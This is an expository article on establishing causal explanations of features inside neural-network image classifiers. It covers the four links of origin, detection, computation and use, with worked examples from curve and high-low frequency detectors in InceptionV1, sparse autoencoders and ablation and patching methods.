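# Recovering causally explained features from neural network image classifiers, and how often it succeeds

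## What a full causal account of an image feature must show

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or types of rock. A training procedure runs the network on many labelled images and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the right class usually gets the highest score. In the process, the network learns to represent properties of images that no programmer chose, such as curves, fur or wheels. Researchers have been trying to explain these properties for over a decade, partly to catch classifiers that give right answers for bad reasons, and partly in the hope that a network has detected something in the images that experts overlooked.

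Explanations of image features vary widely in how much they establish. One may show only that some part of a network becomes active on pictures of dogs, without showing what about the dogs activates it, how the weights produce that activity, or whether the classifier's answer depends on that activity.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A layer of a convolutional classifier holds many small grids of weights, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. The network slides each grid across the image. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, together with a constant (the bias). A function named ReLU, for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The activation of unit j is therefore

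a_j = max(0, b_j + Σ_i w_ij · a_i)

where the a_i are numbers from the layer before, the w_ij are weights and b_j is the bias. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier unit pushes this one up, and a negative weight means that it holds this one down. The next layer does the same to these activations. After the last layer, one more weighted sum gives each class a score, or logit, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

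A class's probability can rise without its score rising. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what networks respond to, notes that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely. A claim that some property "raises the classifier's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the score or the probability rose.

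A unit is one neuron or one channel, a channel being the set of neurons that apply the same grid of weights at different positions. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, either with one unit or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several units in a layer. Directions matter because single units can be hard to name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The unit is in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional classifier with about 10,000 neurons, which researchers have studied more closely by hand than any other. A unit with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

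A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation.

Definitions of "feature" have become more demanding. The glossary in *Zoom In* counts any single number computed from the input as a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, requires that a feature's activation both predict a concept and make a causal difference to it. Under this newer definition, researchers must do at least some causal testing before they can call something a feature.

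### Tools for looking inside

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and uses derivatives to change the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Because every change is made to raise the activation, the method separates causes of the activation from things that merely accompany it. Without constraints, however, it produces fine-grained noise unlike any photograph. Practitioners therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but when these are strong, it becomes unclear which parts of the image came from the network and which from the constraints. A single image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives an example in which the first image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further images, optimised to differ from one another,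 showed that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it.

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions to which a method attributes a classifier's decision. Location alone is often not enough to identify the feature responsible. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, note that a bird's wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch on the wing cannot show whether the classifier relied on shape or pattern.

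A saliency map may highlight an area that the network does not rely on. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark lay on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second it lay on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version came to rely on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the class. Yet five saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for over 45% of the variance in how much importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether training had tied the watermark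 to a class accounted for at most 3%. The study did not test Grad-CAM, a popular method in applied work, so these figures do not carry over to it directly.

Ablation removes a unit or connection, or replaces its value with a constant, and then runs the network again. It is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to an image, unit or connection made to find out what follows. Barez and colleagues write the effect of ablating components S on an input x as

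s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the network and M is whatever number the researcher cares about, such as one class's score. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average or random noise, and the answer can depend on that choice.

### Four links

Suppose that a classifier trained to identify rocks from microscope photographs contains a unit that becomes active on photographs with ooids. Ooids are rounded or oval grains with concentric layers, up to about two millimetres across, and they identify a carbonate rock called oolitic packstone. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning for automatic rock classification*, trained classifiers on microscope photographs of this rock and five others. A full account of the unit must establish four links, here called origin, detection, computation and use.

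A cue is any property of the image itself that could help tell classes apart, and its origin is the reason it goes with the class. Ooids grow as carbonate settles in layers around a small nucleus in shallow, agitated water, and a rock without them would not be oolitic packstone, so the link will hold for samples from any quarry. The scale bars in the same photographs go with the class for a reason unrelated to geology. Zheng and colleagues used one style of bar for oolitic packstone and feldspathic arenite and another for the other four rocks, so the first style narrows six candidates to two. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but not where people mean to use the classifier. Distinguishing a shortcut from a sound cue requires evidence from outside the network, either from knowledge of the subject or from records of how the pictures were collected.

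Detection concerns which image property activates the feature. A photograph of an ooid contains a round outline, rings, a typical grain size and certain colours, and the unit might respond to any of these. Feature visualization and photographs sorted by how strongly they activate the unit help narrow this down. Drawn test images help more because the experimenter can vary one property at a time, such as by showing a plain disc, then rings without an outline, then a square with concentric layers. If the plain disc activates the unit as strongly as the ooid does, the unit detects round grains, and a sandstone with well-rounded quartz would also activate it.

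To explain a feature's computation, the researcher has to show how the weights produce the response from earlier features. An ooid unit, for example, might have positive weights from curve-detecting units, arranged in a ring, and negative weights from units that detect straight edges. A tidy pattern like this is suggestive, but a successful prediction is better evidence. Olah and colleagues propose testing an explanation of a circuit by using it to predict what will happen when the researcher edits the circuit's weights.

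Use is what the network does with the feature, and it needs separate evidence from the other links. A unit could detect ooids perfectly and still have no influence on the answer if its outgoing weights are close to zero or their effects cancel. Researchers can test for use by ablating the unit and measuring how far the score for oolitic packstone falls and whether the scores for other rocks also change.

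Published evidence tends to cover some links better than others. Of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors in InceptionV1, four concern detection, two concern computation and one concerns use by later features. None concerns origin, which hardly needs arguing for curves, and none includes a measured effect on a class score.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose a classifier has only two cues to work with, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and computes its score for oolitic packstone as

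score = 2 × crack + 0.5 × grain

Suppose also that every slide of oolitic packstone in the collection happens to have a crack and no other slide does. Both cues then equal 1 on all the oolitic packstone images and 0 on all the rest, and the scores are 2.5 and 0. Crack and grain each correlate perfectly with both the class and the score. Another classifier that computes 0.5 × crack + 2 × grain would give identical scores on every image in the collection, so no one could tell from those scores which classifier they have.

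Erasing a cue from an image shows how much the classifier's score depends on it. In an image of oolitic packstone, erasing the crack lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, while erasing the grain lowers it only to 2. The crack has four times the effect of the grain, although a geologist would want the classifier to rely on the grain.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a cue C on a classifier f as a difference between two expected scores:

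effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image and E is an average over images. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(C = 1) means that someone has put the cue into every image, rather than selecting the images that already had it. If half the slides are oolitic packstone, putting a crack into every slide gives an average score of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25, and removing all cracks gives 0.25, so the effect of the crack is 2. The same calculation for the grain gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Without the "do", we compare images that already have the cue with images that lack it, and the difference is 2.5 for both cues.

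The effect also depends on which output the researcher measures. If the classifier answers "oolitic packstone" whenever the score exceeds 1, adding or erasing the grain never changes an answer in this collection, so the grain's effect on decisions is zero.

A feature can correlate strongly with a class without affecting the network's score for that class. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Swapping the colours in the test images did not change the network's answers, so colour had no effect. Yet colour received the maximum score of 1.0 from TCAV, an established method that rates how much a concept matters to a class using a direction in the network's activations.

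A drawn bar is easy to recolour, but a photograph is harder to edit because the edit should change only the cue. Goyal and colleagues observe that, to measure how a doctor's sex affects a classifier for doctors, one would want the same picture with a woman in the same clothes and position. They used a second network to generate such pairs, but acknowledge that it can learn the correlations they wanted to remove.

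Sani and colleagues try to infer what explains a network's output from observational data, without intervening. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation, under which X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In their simulation, a response depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles correlated with the response. They trained a network on 5,000 such images, withheld the labels for circles, and ran an algorithm that infers causal structure from patterns of statistical independence. The algorithm classed rectangles as correlates, not causes, of the network's output. This is correct for the simulated response but only probable for the network, because the argument that the network followed the true causes rests on its 81% accuracy, and the study reports no test with the rectangles edited out.

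Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims into three levels, also due to Pearl. They write about language models, but the levels apply equally well to the ooid unit. An association supports the claim that the unit's activation predicts the presence of ooids. An intervention, such as ablation, supports the claim that changing the unit changes the score under the conditions tested. It does not show that this unit is the mechanism the network uses to recognise the rock, because other units may do the same job. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the network would have classified this photograph as dolomite if its ooids had been missing. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled data. For an image classifier, the main difficulty seems to be the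 edit. Anyone can rerun a fixed network on an altered photograph, but it is much harder to be sure that the alteration removed the ooids and changed nothing else.

### Generality, purity and completeness

An effect found on a handful of images is only the start of a full causal account. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) separates the claim that curves cause a unit to fire, rather than something that accompanies them, from two further claims. Many of the images that most excited one unit showed clocks, which are full of curves, so the unit could have been responding to clocks rather than to curves.

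Generality means that the account holds for all variants of the cue. An ooid unit, for example, should respond to large, small and oval ooids, and to ooids under different lighting. Purity means that nothing except the cue activates the feature. A researcher can disprove generality by testing a single variant that the feature misses. Purity is harder to establish, because the counterexample may be something that nobody thought of and that appears once in ten thousand images. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on curve detectors shows that any other trigger must be rare or weak, but cannot rule one out.

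Completeness depends on how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves unexplained. Barez and colleagues offer two relevant measures. Necessity is the share of the output that disappears when the researcher ablates the proposed components, and sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else. For an oolitic packstone image in the two-cue classifier, ablating the crack term removes 2 of the 2.5 points and keeping only the crack term preserves 2 of the 2.5, so both measures equal 0.8.

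Necessity and sufficiency agree here only because the score is a plain sum. If the classifier took the larger of the two cues instead, ablating the crack would not lower the score, because the grain alone would produce the same score. The crack would then have necessity 0 and sufficiency 1. If the classifier took the smaller of the two, the crack would have necessity 1 and sufficiency 0. Correlations alone can't distinguish these classifiers, and running only one of the two tests could lead someone to badly misjudge the crack's role in some of them.

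*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, uses sufficiency to test whether an explanation is complete. The test replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that passes is approximately complete for that behaviour and that kind of replacement. An explanation trimmed to the fewest possible parts may still leave out variables that matter on rare inputs. Causal claims based on activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's run on another, assume that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state this assumption.

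Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. They cite no study for that range, and most of the work they survey concerns language models, so it is at best a rough guide for image classifiers. Researchers have not agreed on how much an account must explain to count as complete, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold may lack a theoretical basis.

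## Evidence from the weights: curve detectors and other features of early vision

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 probably have the fullest published account of any learned image feature. Ten of them are in layer 3b, the last of the five layers that researchers call early vision. The work on them is part of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that the online journal Distill began publishing in 2020. Its contributors wanted to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1 responds to and how it connects to the others. Distill labelled the series early-stage exploratory research, and much of the evidence consists of pictures of weights and activations.

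At the time, researchers disagreed about whether the units of a network respond to properties people can name. Most accepted that first-layer units detect edges, but there was much more doubt about claims of ear or face detectors. Some sceptics thought networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns too faint for people to see. Curves are between edges and ears in complexity and are easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for someone to trace every connection back to the input.

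Each of the ten units responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. One might respond most to an arch, and another to the same arch turned on its side. Brightness, colour and texture make little difference, although the units respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The Circuits researchers did not count units for circles, spirals or S-shapes as curve detectors, because those units respond to larger shapes made up of curves.

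### What activates a curve detector

Images optimised to activate a curve detector always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the images. If the unit had responded about equally to curves and to something else, some of the images should have shown the other thing. However, optimised images show only what activates a unit most strongly. A unit that responds strongly to curves could also respond weakly to something unrelated, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones in ordinary photographs.

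To check this, the researchers studied one unit, 3b:379, in detail. It is active in about 11% of cases across ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so a typical image patch leaves it well short of firing. When they sorted patches by this value, the highest ones contained curves like those in the optimised images. Weakly positive patches contained imperfect curves, for example ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Patches near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative had curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

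One researcher then labelled over 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each activation band, so rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", and they separated cleanly by activation.

Equal sampling flatters the unit, though. At their natural frequencies, strong activations are so rare that they disappear from a plot of the distribution, and most of the patches that count as curves seem to fall where the unit is silent or barely active. The researchers put this down partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. They also proposed a different measure, which weights each activation by its size. The expected activation of a unit is

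E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of activation a. With invented numbers, an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand patches contributes 0.5 to this sum, while an activation of 10 that occurs once in fifty contributes only 0.2. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55% of the expected activation.

That leaves 45% for patches in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. The researchers examined these patches using attribution. A unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so the contribution of each earlier unit at each position is its activation times the weight. The researchers made pictures of these contributions, which revealed faint curves in many of the patches. The labeller, who had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, may well have missed them. This is plausible, but the pictures depend on earlier layers that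 contain their own curve detectors, so a second labeller would have been a more independent check.

The researchers also drew curves, which let them vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The orientation had to be about right, but the radius could vary widely, and changing the colour or fill had little effect. Tight curves activated the detectors over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, as expected, because a full circle contains every orientation of curve and a straight line contains none.

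The researchers also tested whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the detectors by drawing corners. Corners produced weaker responses, which were strongest when the corner most resembled the preferred curve and grew as the researchers rounded it. Straight edges also produced weak responses within a narrow range of orientations. The detectors seem to respond weakly to these shapes because they resemble curves, which makes it less likely that they also detect a second, unrelated feature.

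In the same drawings, some changes of orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the unit's activation by several standard deviations. "Responds to curves" therefore describes the unit's average behaviour well but doesn't reliably predict its exact activation on a particular image. The researchers expected changes to individual pixels to reveal worse failures, because pixels allow far more variation than the two drawing parameters.

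When Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one of the ten curve detectors, its activation gradually fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They conclude that the ten units detect rotated versions of the same feature and together cover all 360 degrees. However, a plot of the units' responses to drawn curves shows that the coverage is uneven, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, called double curve detectors, each respond to curves in two orientations and partly fill these gaps.

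### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 assembles curves in stages. First-layer units respond to short edges at particular angles. Later units combine these into rough lines, and by the third and fourth layers the network has line detectors and small or early curve detectors. The units in 3b combine the lines and early curves.

The clearest part of the mechanism is the connection from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. It consists of a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position where the early detector might be active. The positive weights form a curve across the grid, with small negative weights or zeros around them, so the full detector adds up evidence from short pieces of curve that lie along the path of a longer one. The weights from an early detector for the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

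A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this works. The grid for early arch detectors has a weight of 1 at five positions along an arch and 0 elsewhere. The grid for early detectors of upside-down arches has −1 at the same five positions, and the unit's bias is −3. A complete arch activates the early arch detectors at all five positions, which gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the unit fires. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. An upside-down arch that crosses three of the positions gives −3 − 3 = −6. Opposing curves therefore produce the most negative values, as they did among the photographs.

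Curve detectors in the two layers before 3b respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, an effect the researchers call an echo. The units in 3b have no echoes, and the negative weights may also explain this difference.

When an early and a full detector differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. The whole pattern of weights rotates from one full detector to the next. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues, 2020) treats this as part of a general tendency of networks to learn many transformed copies of one feature, connected by symmetric weights. Understanding one copy mostly explains the others, which reduces the amount to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

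The published 5 × 5 grids only approximate the weights that InceptionV1 uses. The network first reduces the earlier layer to a small number of channels, then applies 5 × 5 weights to those. The grids are the product of the two steps' weights and ignore the ReLU between them. Each curve detector also has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand. They saw no sign of a second trigger in the weights, but many small weights can have a large combined effect.

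A good test of the explanation is to build the circuit from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, choosing the weights of an artificial version by hand. Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researcher set the network's parameters, around 50,000 in total, without looking at the learned weights. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the responses of the hand-set units approximate those of the learned ones.

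The success of the hand-set detectors is much stronger evidence than a diagram, because weights based on a mistaken idea of the algorithm would probably not have detected curves. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient for drawn curves. However, the hand-set detectors handle colours and textures less well than the originals, so InceptionV1 must be doing something that the explanation leaves out, and some of the unexplained small weights may be responsible. Agreement on drawings also does not show how well the later layers would work if the hand-set units replaced the learned ones.

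Those later layers use curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights are arranged as one would expect. In the next layer, 4a, curve detectors become harder to tell apart from object detectors. One unit there looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers decided that "tilted circle in three dimensions" was a better name.

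Curve detectors respond more strongly when small lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and there is still no agreed explanation for this. The researchers found the effect in several networks, including some trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. A cell in the visual cortex of a macaque may respond in a similar way. The effect might reflect objects in the training photographs, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with markings around the rim. It might help later units detect fur. It could also be a side effect of how the network distinguishes a line from its surroundings. These explanations differ on whether the small lines are part of what the unit detects, so even the account of what it detects is not quite complete.

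The researchers expected to study the curve family in a week, but it took them months. They argue that this overstates the effort needed to understand a unit, since they had grasped the basics at first glance and the later experiments mostly confirmed them. That is reassuring about curves, but first impressions of other units may be wrong, and only the slower work would reveal the error.

### A feature nobody predicted

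*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a that nobody had thought to look for. They respond when an image has fine detail on one side and coarse or smooth areas on the other. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Unlike these units, curve detectors were expected, because neuroscientists had found curve-detecting cells in animals long before the Circuits thread. Success with curves alone might only mean that researchers can explain features they already expect.

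One of these units responds to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, and to the mesh of a microphone. It also responds to the text of a watermark, so a change in the level of detail is enough to activate it, even without an object's edge. The researchers confirmed this with drawn test patterns that had a different frequency on each side. They varied the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies, and found that each unit preferred a limited range of orientations. Like the curve detectors, the units form a family that covers the full circle of orientations.

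The weights are evidence that the network builds high-low detectors from units that respond to texture at any angle, with fine-texture units on one side and coarse-texture units on the other. The same two groups of earlier units feed all the high-low detectors. The network could instead have combined earlier units that already respond to a contrast in a particular direction.

To check that the groups were real, the researchers used a method called non-negative matrix factorization. If W_j(c, p) is the weight from earlier unit c at position p to detector j, the method looks for an approximation

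W_j(c, p) ≈ h(c) · s_j(p) + l(c) · t_j(p)

h(c) and l(c) measure how much each earlier unit belongs to the first and second group. They cannot be negative and are the same for every detector. s_j and t_j specify where in the grid each group excites or inhibits detector j. The method uses no information about frequency, but when the researchers tested the two groups on drawn textures, the first responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones. Orientation made little difference to either group's response.

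The two spatial patterns are also very nearly opposites, t_j ≈ −s_j, which simplifies the account further. Let H(p) be the total activity of the high-frequency group at position p, weighted by h, and L(p) the same for the low-frequency group. The detector's value before the bias and the ReLU is then about

Σ_p s_j(p) · (H(p) − L(p))

At each position, the unit subtracts coarse detail from fine detail. It adds the results from one side of the grid and subtracts those from the other.

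One exception is an earlier unit that is weighted like a detector of fine detail, although it responds to a contrast between textures and so would be expected to contribute through its own orientation. Another is that the high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the optimised images.

In the next layer, 3b, high-low detectors contribute mainly to units that detect the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty units in 3b with the largest total weights from them, eight take part in boundary detection. These units mostly respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because the sharp object can be on either side of a boundary. Negative weights from high-low detectors inhibit a unit where the level of detail changes, which lets it respond to unbroken surfaces.

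The detectors plausibly arise because photographers tend to focus on their subject and leave the background blurred, so a change in sharpness often marks the edge of an object. Training the same network on pictures with everything in focus would test this explanation, since the detectors should then be weaker or absent. Similar detectors also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, 29% to 33% of the way through the layers, and in a version of AlexNet trained on places. All of these networks learned from photographs, however, so the finding is consistent with the blur explanation but doesn't test it.

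Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low detectors might be a feature found first in artificial networks and later in brains. The Bernstein Network, a research network for computational neuroscience, has described newly discovered visual neurons whose receptive fields have two parts tuned to different spatial frequencies. These neurons only partly resemble high-low detectors, because one part responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the mouth and nose of a face. A high-low detector needs no particular arrangement on either side.

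### Dog heads and cars

Later features are harder to explain in the same way, because they depend on more layers and it is less obvious what to draw. One unit in layer 4b responds to pictures of dog heads, but Olah considers that it might instead detect snouts over a large area or a kind of fur found only on heads. Optimised images showed a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the unit detects the whole head. This evidence needs some caution, because the first optimised image for the fur unit also looked like a dog's head.

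Unlike the pictures, the weights show that InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways over three layers for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit combines them and responds to both. Consistent with this account, units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side, and the excitatory weights for the two directions extend differently from the centre, so that the snouts meet at the same point. A simpler network could have added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occurred. InceptionV1 also does some of this through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, and Olah and colleagues do not say how much of the response comes from these connections.

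Olah also reports that when the researchers removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector from this circuit, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result connects a feature to the classifier's answers, which none of the seven arguments for curve detectors does. The slides give the result in one line, so it is unclear how often the errors occurred or whether animals that faced left were entirely unaffected.

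A car unit in layer 4c has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom, which matches the layout of a car. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves units, since dogs and cars seldom appear together and later layers can recover each one. Tracing how the network uses the car feature from there means following a pattern across all of these units, even though they mainly respond to something else.

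On the four links, the published evidence for these features compares as follows.

| Feature | Origin | Detection | Computation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Hardly in doubt; not tested | Strong, apart from the response to perpendicular lines | Strong for the main weights; many small ones unexplained | Traced to later shape units |
| High-low frequency | Plausible (blurred backgrounds); not tested | Strong | Strong, with a few exceptions | Traced to boundary units |
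| Dog heads | Hardly in doubt, as many ImageNet classes are dog breeds | Moderate | Partial; direct connections left unmeasured | Removing one unit causes errors |
| Cars | Hardly in doubt | Moderate | Outline only | Traced one layer further, into units shared with dogs |

The evidence in the last column is the weakest, and reading weights cannot strengthen it. Boundary detectors receive input from edges and colour contrasts as well as from high-low detectors. A large weight means that the high-low detectors can affect a boundary detector, but the other inputs might be enough without them. In that case, removing the high-low detectors would change few of the classifier's answers.

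### Later attempts to find the missing pieces

A later paper, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), tested the idea that networks assemble shapes from oriented parts. It used pruning, which removes connections while trying to preserve a unit's response to chosen images. For a unit that responds to circles, arcs at different rotations relied on separable connections, while arcs at the same rotation but different sizes relied on shared ones. In a control, pruning for images of terriers and for images of metal cylinders gave separable circuits, but splitting the combined images at random gave circuits that largely overlapped. So the method does not find separate circuits for just any two sets of images.

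The gaps between the ten curve detectors turned out to be partly a result of looking at single units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where each d_i is a direction in the layer, f_i(x) says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. A penalty on the activities keeps most of them at zero for any one input. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as there were units in the part of the layer under study.

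Some of the resulting features matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations for which no single unit existed. Gorton tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had done, so the two sets of results are directly comparable. InceptionV1 had apparently been representing curves at these missing orientations across units that appeared to detect other things.

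The double curve detectors are a natural place to look for such hidden features. The autoencoder split one of them, 3b:359, into two ordinary curve features and a third that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty discourages extra active features, so it might produce this result whatever the network itself does. It would help to test the network directly, for example by removing one curve direction and checking whether the later units for the other curve still work.

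The method also revises the description of at least one unit from the high-low frequency work. That work describes unit 3b:376 as an object boundary detector that receives input from high-low detectors. Gorton describes it as preferring boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Researchers explaining how the network uses high-low detectors might therefore need to specify which of these two features the detectors feed into.

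Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. Layer 3b consists of parallel branches, and the main autoencoder covered only the 5 × 5 branch because Gorton assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. Gorton later trained autoencoders on the whole layer and found that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. The new curve features are still valid, but others probably remain undiscovered. The study establishes only what activates the new features. Nobody has yet analyzed their weights and how later layers use them, as has been done for the original ten curve detectors.

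Symmetry may make that task easier. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on synthetic images and found that a single matrix could describe how the activations change when an image rotates. Building this symmetry into sparse autoencoders made their features more useful for later tasks. A researcher who knows the matrix could in principle find one curve feature and calculate where its rotated copies should be, including any that no single unit represents. Photographs are a harder case because the objects in them, such as dogs, don't appear equally often at every angle.

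A more radical option is to build classifiers whose weights are easier to read in the first place. Pearce and colleagues took this approach with bilinear networks, in work for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. It multiplies pairs of inputs, so that an output such as a class score has the form

y = Σ_ij B_ij · x_i · x_j

The numbers B_ij can always form a symmetric matrix, and standard linear algebra then rewrites the score exactly as

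y = Σ_m λ_m · (v_m · x)²

If the inputs are pixels, each v_m is a picture. The classifier measures how well the image matches that picture and squares the result, and λ_m sets how strongly a match raises or lowers the score. Finding these patterns requires no photographs. It also doesn't require ignoring any ReLU, whereas the 5 × 5 grids for curves did.

Because the formula contains a square, a pattern and its photographic negative count equally unless the layer also has a constant input. Adding a second bilinear layer produces products of four inputs, which have no equally simple breakdown. The method works only for networks designed with bilinear layers, so it cannot recover the missing parts of the account of InceptionV1.

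## Evidence from changing units and connections inside the network

Weights show how a feature could affect the classifier's answer, but to find out how it actually does, researchers change something inside the network and run it again. For example, when they removed InceptionV1's right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Olah offered this result as a check against self-deception in this kind of research.

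An ablation like this one has four steps:

1. Choose some images and an output to measure, such as the score for the correct class, and run the unchanged network.
2. Run the same images again, but replace the chosen unit's activation with a constant, often zero, at every position.
3. Let the later layers compute from the altered activations, and record how the output changes.
4. Repeat the test on images that the unit should not affect, and with other units removed instead.

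The fourth step matters most for the interpretation. If removing any other unit from the same layer had caused the same errors, those errors would not be evidence that this unit detects right-facing heads. Olah's slide does not include this comparison.

The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on which images are tested. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit seldom lowers a classifier's overall accuracy by much, but significantly lowers its accuracy on a few classes. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on 5 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points, and the unit would look useless. The paper therefore also measures the largest drop in any single class.

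### Copying activations between images

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another image, instead of with a constant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three runs of the network. With a photograph of a zebra and a copy in which someone has painted the zebra out, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the zebra photograph (the source) and save the activation of interest.
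2. Run it on the painted-out copy (the target) and record the zebra score.
3. Run it on the painted-out copy again, but put the saved activation in place of the network's own, and let the later layers continue from there.

A convenient way to express the result is

effect = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

where each m is the measured output, here the zebra score. If the score is 10 with the zebra, 2 without it and 8 after patching, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the difference.

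We can also patch activations from the painted-out copy into the zebra photograph. Putting the photograph's activation into the painted-out copy tests whether it is enough to restore the score, and replacing it in the photograph with the copy's activation tests whether the score depends on it. The two tests can disagree, as sufficiency and necessity did for the classifier that takes the larger of two cues.

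### What a network stores and what it uses

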